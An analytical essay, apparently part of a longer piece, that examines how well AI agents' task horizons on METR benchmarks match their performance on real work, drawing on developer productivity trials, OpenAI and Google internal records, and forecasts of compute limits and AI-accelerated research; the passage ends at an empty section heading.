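METR's best-known experiment on high-context work tested whether AI helps people who already know a project, not whether it can replace them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

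Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts of how long individual jobs would take were reasonably good, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

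These tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't measure how AI affects programmers now. The trial is still useful for what it showed about context. AI slowed people down more on work they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. It helped more with unfamiliar work. One programmer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a project's workflow, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said the model lacked information about what data the code would have to handle and about the need to keep one odd-looking line for compatibility with older versions.

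Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: familiarity with the project, undocumented knowledge, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output and overconfidence in AI. They call the evidence on familiarity moderate, and they collected the relevant ratings for only the second half of the jobs. The evidence for undocumented knowledge comes from what the programmers told them.

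The slowdown must reflect the programmers' overconfidence in the AI as well as the model's ability. They were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who judged correctly when it would help should not have ended up much slower. But they tried it often, accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes implies that it could complete about 35% of two-hour tasks alone, so it should save its users some time. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, people with a weaker model were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that needed no knowledge of an existing project. The people and tools also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of context, but the difference is in the direction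 the objection predicts.

### Why the second trial is hard to read

If newer tools have closed part of the gap, the same insiders should now work faster with AI on their own projects. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It cut the new recruits' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

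Neither result rules out zero effect, and both are probably too low. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

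A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose AI cuts the time for 30% of a programmer's tasks by 60% and the time for the rest by 10%, and every task would take equally long without AI. Across all the tasks, AI saves 25% of the time. If the programmer withholds the whole first group from the trial, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Timing had also become unreliable, because some programmers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts the results for selection and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speedup from recent models as material. That is probably right, but the trial is very weak evidence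 for how large the speedup is.

The returning programmers' results fit the view that better tools help even insiders. Taken at face value, AI went from increasing their time by 19% to reducing it by 18% within about a year. The new recruits' results fit the context objection less well. Their projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where undocumented knowledge should matter less and AI should help more, but their measured time saving was smaller than the returning programmers'. The difference may mean nothing, given such wide intervals and so much selection, but the trial doesn't support the idea that context was still the main obstacle.

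METR has since tried a design that avoids this selection problem by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. But a shared task cannot draw on years of work on one's own project, so the design measures progress between models and doesn't answer the question about insiders.

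### Supplying the missing context

Another reply is that people can give agents the context they lack. An agent can read a project's documentation, keep notes from earlier sessions and process long stretches of code at once. If missing information is the main handicap, agents with good notes should perform nearly as well as insiders where the relevant knowledge is written down, and fall short mainly where insiders have not recorded what they know.

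Early evidence suggested that agents used context poorly even when it was written down. In one of METR's tasks, the instructions told agents that a local file described the interface they had to use. The agents that Kwa and colleagues studied typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after getting an error. Later models seem to need less help. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial recalls that models released a few months later could do far more with less guidance, and found it much harder to believe that AI was still a hindrance. This account is plausible, coming from someone who knew the code, but participants in the same trial had misjudged their own speed by a wide margin.

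Neither of METR's developer trials tested this reply directly, because both compared working with AI to working without it. A direct test would compare agents given a project's accumulated notes with agents working without them. Even if the notes helped a lot, this test wouldn't measure how much time insiders spend writing and updating them.

Where agents still lack context, insiders have to supply it when they review the agents' work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. One would expect this if agents wrote code without knowing what insiders know, although careless code would also cause more revisions.

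If people must still review the code that agents write, longer task horizons can raise a team's output only so far. Suppose writing code takes 80% of a team's effort and reviewing it takes 20%. If agents did all the writing without using any of the team's time, output could rise at most fivefold, and if each review then took 30% longer, the limit would fall to about 3.8 times. Raising the limit would require agents to take over reviewing, where knowing the project probably matters most.

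## What AI companies' records of their own work show

Researchers at AI companies give agents tasks from projects they know well. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at this work. These are the first large datasets on how agents perform tasks that employees chose to delegate. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses these data to argue that METR-style horizons are more than 30 times longer than horizons on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing.

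### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI has published the most detailed records. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff had used coding agents since January. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), added data up to October.

For the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The records cover most agent use by the research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

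Leaving out the unclear cases could change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier leaves 30% of sessions unclear and labels 46% of the rest successful. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. On a curve of average slope, that range corresponds to about two doublings of the horizon.

The September report also counted tasks as successful when people had intervened. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. OpenAI also updated its method for the November figures, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

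### Success by length and kind of task

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results for two bands of task length.

| Estimated human time | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were finishing nearly half of the shorter tasks alone, twice the share in March, and more than a third of the longer ones. The log-odds of success rose by about 1.2 in seven months, or 2.0 a year. A task horizon that doubles every 3.6 months implies the same yearly gain on METR's tasks.

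Success varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the difference would equal four doublings of the horizon, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The tasks may well differ in length, so the true gap could be smaller.

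This spread doesn't fit a division between coding, which agents do well, and everything else. Agents do badly at writing inference code, even though it is programming and a program can check much of it. Perhaps this is because the code has to be fast as well as correct and has to fit into a large system that insiders know well. Many of the problems in a training run may be easy to recognise, although watching for them sounds like a matter of judgment.

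Because success rates vary so much between tasks, the average also depends on what people delegate. If monitoring replaced inference code in a tenth of all requests, overall success would rise by more than five percentage points even if the models did not improve. According to OpenAI's September report, monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, so the records provide very little evidence about how well agents would choose research directions.

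Researchers value the agents highly despite these failure rates. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The trade was hypothetical, and programmers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

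OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because an agent can complete some three-day tasks and still fail most six-hour ones, especially if many of the six-hour ones are poorly defined.

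### Google's evidence on Gemini 4 Argon

Google released comparable data in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model's abilities and limits. Naam uses the card's figures on internal work to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes, slightly shorter than the estimate for OpenAI.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it found that AI was automating some components, with people still involved.

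Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) give an example of that involvement in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. The model worked unattended for 11 hours on Google's open-source software for building agents. It had to find causes of slowness that spanned several of the nearly 800 files. Google's engineers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The accepted changes cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

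The overnight run was worthwhile even though only two of the agent's six proposals were good, because reviewing all six probably takes engineers much less time than finding the two good ones themselves. But with that success rate, the engineers could not have let the agent merge its own changes. Google also chose this example to demonstrate the model at its launch, so it is weak evidence of how typical runs turn out.

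### Naam's comparison, step by step

Naam first converts the companies' success rates into 80% horizons. OpenAI's two October figures allow a rough version of this calculation, which places each success rate at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale. The midpoints are about 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer, one doubling apart. The log-odds of success fall from −0.16 at the first point to −0.62 at the second. Extending a straight line through them to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

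Naam next estimates how the same models would do on METR's tasks, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. ECI has no units of human time, so converting a score to a horizon requires data on models that have both an ECI score and a horizon measured by METR. The relation between the two can then be used to predict another model's horizon from its ECI score.

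Naam then divides the METR-style estimate by the internal horizon. For OpenAI, the internal horizon is 12 minutes and the ratio is 33, which corresponds to a METR-style 80% horizon of about six and a half hours. For Google, the internal horizon is nine minutes and the ratio is 41, which corresponds to about six hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario that projected very rapid progress towards superintelligence, is even further from the companies' internal figures, with projected horizons 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

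A ratio of 33 is five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real research work at these companies would trail METR's tasks by 18 months at the recent doubling time, or by almost three years at the original one. Naam's stronger claim is that the ratio is increasing.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam has added replies to three objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. The main essay's general answer is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut results, while real work is messy. On that view, many of the differences between METR's tasks and the companies' cause the gap, so they are not a reason to dismiss it.

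Using ECI seems to affect the ratios of 33 and 41 only slightly. In METR's November results, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of eight hours on a curve of average slope. That is close to Naam's converted figures, so using METR's direct measurement instead would leave a gap of about the same size.

The conversion works less well for a larger ratio in the same essay. Naam uses ECI to reconstruct the frontier across all companies on September 1 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. On a curve of average slope, that would mean a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks. More than two months later, METR measured a 50% horizon of only about one week. Using METR's eight hours instead of 26.7 lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to 40. The ratio of 133 may be fair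 criticism of forecasters who extrapolate from ECI, but it is a poor estimate of how far METR's measurements are from real work.

The objection about Anthropic applies only to these frontier ratios. An Anthropic lead would raise the frontier above OpenAI's models, but the ratios of 33 and 41 each compare models from the same company. Anthropic could still be better at using its models. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The 26% is a share of all that work, weighted by human time, so it can't be converted into a success rate on delegated tasks. Claude also provided some of the ratings.

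Errors in human times could account for part of the gap, but correcting for a shared timing error by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would only reduce the ratio from 33 to about 14. The companies and METR may also be measuring different people's time, since METR times newcomers. On METR's own code, insiders were five to 18 times faster than newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project, adjusting for that advantage would reduce the ratio of 33 to between two and seven. If newcomers instead take a fixed 80 minutes longer, the ratio falls only to about 26. The gap matters even if this difference explains it, because a company that wants to automate its researchers' work needs agents that can match insiders.

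Impossible tasks can substantially shorten a measured 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or to fix a fault in a system it can't access. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records will include them. If a tenth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be roughly 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be roughly 44 minutes, and no model could exceed 80% on the full set, however short the tasks. People would fail the impossible tasks too, so a fair comparison needs researchers' success rate on the same requests.

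How help is counted matters about as much. METR's agents work alone, but their instructions are written for someone with no other information. A researcher may begin with one vague sentence and expect to clarify it later. Agents completed 35% of the longer tasks alone in October. If people still stepped in on half of the successful ones, the success rate with help allowed would be about 70%. Counting a six-hour task as a failure because it needed a two-minute clarification is right for estimating when agents could do without people, but it understates how much labour they save now.

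The ratio is also larger because it is measured at 80% success. It is 40 at 80%, but about 18 at 50%, where METR's figure is a working week and the rough calculation gives 2 hours 13 minutes. The ratios differ because success falls more slowly with task length in OpenAI's October records (by 0.46 per doubling) than on METR's tasks (by an average of 0.6). Errors in estimated task lengths make such curves flatter, and all of OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, so mislabelled tasks could explain some of the difference between the two ratios.

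Finally, both companies' internal horizons fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get little harder as they get longer. If the same were true of OpenAI's work, going from 12 minutes to 30 would take only a small improvement, and the five doublings would represent about as much improvement as four ordinary ones.

These adjustments are all uncertain and several overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. Some gap is very likely, since METR expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. But the ratio could be several times smaller than 33 for reasons unrelated to agents' ability.

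### Whether the gap is growing

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The slower growth matters more for a forecast than the size of the gap.

Four months is a short time to detect this. On METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months, task horizons would slightly more than double from June to October. The published figures for March and October cover a longer period and allow a rough test, but the result depends on how the curves are drawn.

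| Calculation | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slope for each month | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slope for each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, one slope for both months | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grows, which fits Naam's claim. Success rose slightly more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the October curve is flatter, which holds the 80% horizon down. With one slope for both months, the 80% horizon doubles as fast as METR's. A shared slope predicted better on METR's own data, which is some reason to prefer the last row, but not a strong one, because OpenAI's tasks may behave differently.

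The choice changes the forecast by about 12 years. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's work would reach a working month in about 2041 with a doubling time of 19 months, but in early 2029 with one of 3.5 months. Both dates come from the same four percentages, and changing any of them by a few points would move the 2041 date by years.

The raw gains in success are more reliable because they don't require extrapolating to 80%. Success rose at about the pace METR has recently measured, so these figures give little support to the claim that the gap is widening. They would fit that claim better if researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, since some of the rise could then reflect task choice. OpenAI warned that changes in what people delegate could have affected the comparison.

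The effect could also go the other way, because people tend to hand over harder work as models improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Grouping tasks by length only partly controls for this, since some three-hour tasks are much harder than others.

In a hypothetical example, tasks of two to four hours are either routine or hard. In March, agents succeed on 30% of routine tasks and 5% of hard ones, and 72% of requests are routine, so overall success is 23%. By October, agents succeed on 70% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, but only 40% of requests are routine, so overall success is 46%. If researchers had kept delegating the same mix as in March, it would have been 59%. The change in mix lowers October's measured success by 13 percentage points, about as much as a doubling of the horizon would add.

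In the extreme case, researchers would delegate only tasks that an agent had a fair chance of completing, so success rates would stay roughly constant as models improved, and progress would appear only in the amount of delegated work. That amount has grown quickly. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and in October they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher. The median researcher's daily use, priced at OpenAI's public rates, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of the increase in dollar value reflects a move to more expensive models, and longer running time doesn't guarantee more useful output. Still, researchers probably wouldn't have increased their use so much if agents had stopped getting more useful.

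The classifier could also bias the trend. If it is too lenient with newer models, as the automated judge for the freelance projects was, progress looks faster than it is, which would support Naam. OpenAI says its measures of task success are complex to develop and validate, and calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it. A day before Naam's essay came out, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that included judgment tasks. But METR has not yet expressed the results of those tasks in human time, so they cannot confirm or contradict the growth rate that Naam estimates.

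### What records and benchmarks can each measure

A company's records capture features of real work that METR has to leave out of its tasks or imitate. The agent works in a real codebase for someone with a real purpose, who may be vague, change the goal or interrupt. The records also show how often people step in and which kinds of work they hand over. They show that agents succeed at monitoring training runs three times as often as at writing inference code, which no benchmark could have revealed.

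The companies' records don't cover a fixed set of tasks. METR gives every model the same problems, so a change in the score has to come from the model or from the way METR runs it. METR can also test work that no sensible employee would delegate yet, while the records omit tasks that people keep for themselves. If researchers delegated only a tenth of their work and agents succeeded at all of it, the records would show a 100% success rate even though very little of the work was automated.

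The companies also decide what to publish. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less than OpenAI and for making METR redact the strongest evidence from its assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. OpenAI has called for AI companies to be required to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. But as long as each company defines success for itself, differences between their figures may reflect their definitions more than their models.

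OpenAI could remove most of the doubt about the trend by running October's models on a random sample of the requests that researchers made in March. Both sets of results would then come from the same tasks, and researchers could grade them together without knowing which were old and which were new. This would show how fast agents are improving on real research work. OpenAI could also give an agent a sample of the tasks that researchers had chosen to do themselves, which would show how much easier the delegated tasks are than the rest of the job.

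## Whether the doubling time will hold

Even if horizons grow as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, a forecast also depends on that growth continuing. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it has doubled faster since. The latest doubling time, from November 2026, is 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2. A horizon of one working week would reach one working year in early 2030 at the slower pace and in mid-2028 at the faster one.

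### One trend, two trends or noise

The faster growth is probably not due to chance. On TH1.1, METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. METR switched to new agent software with TH1.1, but that made little difference. On the original tasks, the growth in horizon from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, released 18 months apart, implies a doubling time of 3.7 months with the old software and 3.4 with the new.

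It is harder to tell a single speed-up from a curve that keeps getting steeper. If every doubling took less time than the one before, adding the 2026 models should have shortened the estimate, but the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on TH1.1 and is about 110 days in the November estimate. This suggests that the pace changed once, around 2024, and that growth has been fairly steady since. However, METR calculated the two figures from different tasks, and Moss found that several shapes of growth fit the TH1.1 results about equally well.

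METR published the TH1.1 trends in January 2026, so later models are a test of them. The table extends each trend from Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 and had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. The table gives two dates because some of the models in METR's November report had been out for a while.

| Trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon after 10 months | After 12 months |
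|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 58 hours | 93 hours |

METR's result was about 40 hours, which is at least twice what the long-run seven-month trend predicts and roughly in line with the two faster trends. However, most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If METR's researchers overestimate how long week-long tasks take by a factor of two, the real horizon is about 20 hours and the seven-month trend was fairly accurate.

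### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January, Cotra forecast a task horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March 5, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

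If the horizon was 40 hours in November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will end the year at a little over 50. The January forecast was therefore too low, but the March one will probably be too high by about a factor of two. Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true figure, so a stronger result might have gone unmeasured. Still, a noisy estimate for a single model was enough to raise the forecast more than fourfold.

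Kwa's January projection of one doubling every six to seven months was less accurate, since it implied a horizon of roughly 20 hours by November. In the faster scenario in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, the horizon reaches a working month around 2027. At the recent pace, it would do so in mid-2027.

People also underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic.

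### Limits on computing power

AI companies have multiplied the computing power they use for research and training every year, and they can't do so indefinitely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is the computing power used to train a model, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. E is the computing power researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

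If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the model soon settles into a steady state:

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Horizons and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ was constant. It follows that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

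They checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. They inferred most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks. A single value of γ, about 0.45, accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within families and benchmarks, or 95% after they adjusted for how far each model's balance of size and training data was from the most efficient one. At that value, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Horizons levelled off somewhat at the top, and they did not consider two families decisive.

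For future compute, the analysis uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it is delayed by seven years. More ambitious milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls after the slowdown. If γ also declines, as the levelling off may indicate, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

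One reason to expect slower growth in compute is that larger investments take longer to carry out. Epoch AI estimates that a company spending $30 million to $1 billion can get its chips in about half a year, but one spending $3 billion needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. A company spending around $300 billion needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

Some of these dates are already obsolete, because the one-week horizon has arrived. The model's seven-month doubling time was also an average of two different paces. OpenAI's research compute grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025, but horizon growth sped up in 2024. If horizon growth were simply proportional to compute growth, it could not have sped up then. Something else must have contributed, and its contribution might end before compute growth slows or continue afterwards.

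At the recent pace, the horizon reaches a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. If the doubling time then rises from 3.6 to 7.2 months at the start of 2028, the horizon reaches a working year in early 2029 instead of mid-2028, a delay of about seven months. Limits on compute are therefore a weak objection to forecasts that depend only on month-long tasks, and a much stronger one to forecasts that depend on years of work or very high reliability.

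### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

The 2024 speed-up most likely came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's measure of pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

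A company that starts with very little reinforcement learning can expand it much faster than its total computing power, but only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years, reinforcement learning gets 800 times as much compute, or about 28 times as much each year. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute can soon grow only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than half the earlier rate.

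On this account, growth should return to roughly the seven-month pace once the share stops rising, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. METR's November result shows no such slowdown yet. The argument could still be right, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in early 2026 and may have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning. But that possibility makes the argument less useful for forecasting, since anyone predicting a slowdown has to show both that gains from reinforcement learning are running out and that no other source of progress is about to replace them.

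### Why growth might exceed an exponential

If an AI agent could do every task that people can, however long, no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI ever becomes that capable, its horizon must outgrow any exponential at some point.

The horizon can jump without any speed-up in the underlying ability. If tasks stop getting harder for an AI beyond a certain length, a small gain in ability could be enough. Cotra suggests this may happen because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might then make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but thinks it could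 work for a surprisingly large class of software.

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the hours one person needs. A project that would take one person three years may take a team four months, and the four months may better reflect the part of the work that can't be divided among people. On this scale, very long horizons would look less impressive, and a sudden jump in the usual measure could correspond to modest progress.

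The argument shows that growth must speed up eventually, but not when. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The infinitely many remaining doublings then take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, that date moves to November 2032. Yet in the 10% case the next two doublings finish only 11 days earlier than they would at a constant pace. No measurement METR could make in the coming months would detect that difference, even though the choice between 5% and 10% moves the final date by three years.

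### AI that speeds up AI research

More direct evidence for faster growth in 2027 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), for which Anthropic provided data on its training runs, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. As Mowshowitz reports, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

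Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed parts include the analysis of bottlenecks and, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report would not have settled the matter.

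The main evidence still public is a chart of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chart's slope rose by a factor of about 1.9 when METR included unreleased models, compared with an earlier estimate of 1.7. The data for public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well. The distinction matters because, unlike a one-time jump from a bigger model, a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains every month.

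METR's horizons show less acceleration than Anthropic's index. If the 131-day doubling time had halved after Opus 4.5, the longest horizon would have reached about 255 hours within a year, or more than six working weeks. The longest METR found was about one working week. A speed-up of 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, would have led to 66 hours, which is much closer to that result. The horizon and the index cover different models and tasks, and a point on the index need not correspond to a fixed number of doublings. But a forecaster who applies Anthropic's twofold figure to METR's trend is combining two measures that gave different results over the past year.

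#### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra argues that a twofold speed-up in progress implies a far larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that about ten times as much is needed. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

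The result depends heavily on how much labour matters. Whitfill and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.67 for labour at OpenAI. With that value instead of 0.5, tripling the pace of discovery takes about five times as much labour instead of nine. Kwa (2026) used a different method and reached a more cautious figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that if the quality of each line had not changed, every standard economic model would put the gain per researcher from coding agents alone at more than twofold. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

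If progress makes AI better at research, and better research brings more progress, the acceleration could feed itself. Cotra's naive extrapolation from this reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on whether AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The labour version of Whitfill and colleagues' model makes this exact. Suppose AI does the research, and the labour it supplies grows as A^θ, where A is again the level of the algorithms. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, the growth rate of A is proportional to

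A^(αλθ − β)

where α is labour's exponent. Growth accelerates by itself only if α·θ·(λ/β) is greater than 1. With the values they cite for OpenAI, 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, and with θ equal to 1, the product is 0.64. AI then speeds up research, but the effect fades unless companies keep adding computing power. For the loop to sustain itself, θ would have to exceed about 1.6, meaning that doubling the quality of the algorithms would have to triple the useful research labour.

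That isn't absurd, because a better model may do work that no number of copies of a worse one could do, and better algorithms also make it cheaper to run more copies. But nobody has measured θ, and the other two values are rough estimates from one company. Whitfill and colleagues excluded such a loop from their forecast by assuming that experimental compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. Their forecast of long delays and Cotra's of very short ones therefore depend largely on whether more labour can keep improving algorithms without more computing power.

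### Why the indicators disagree

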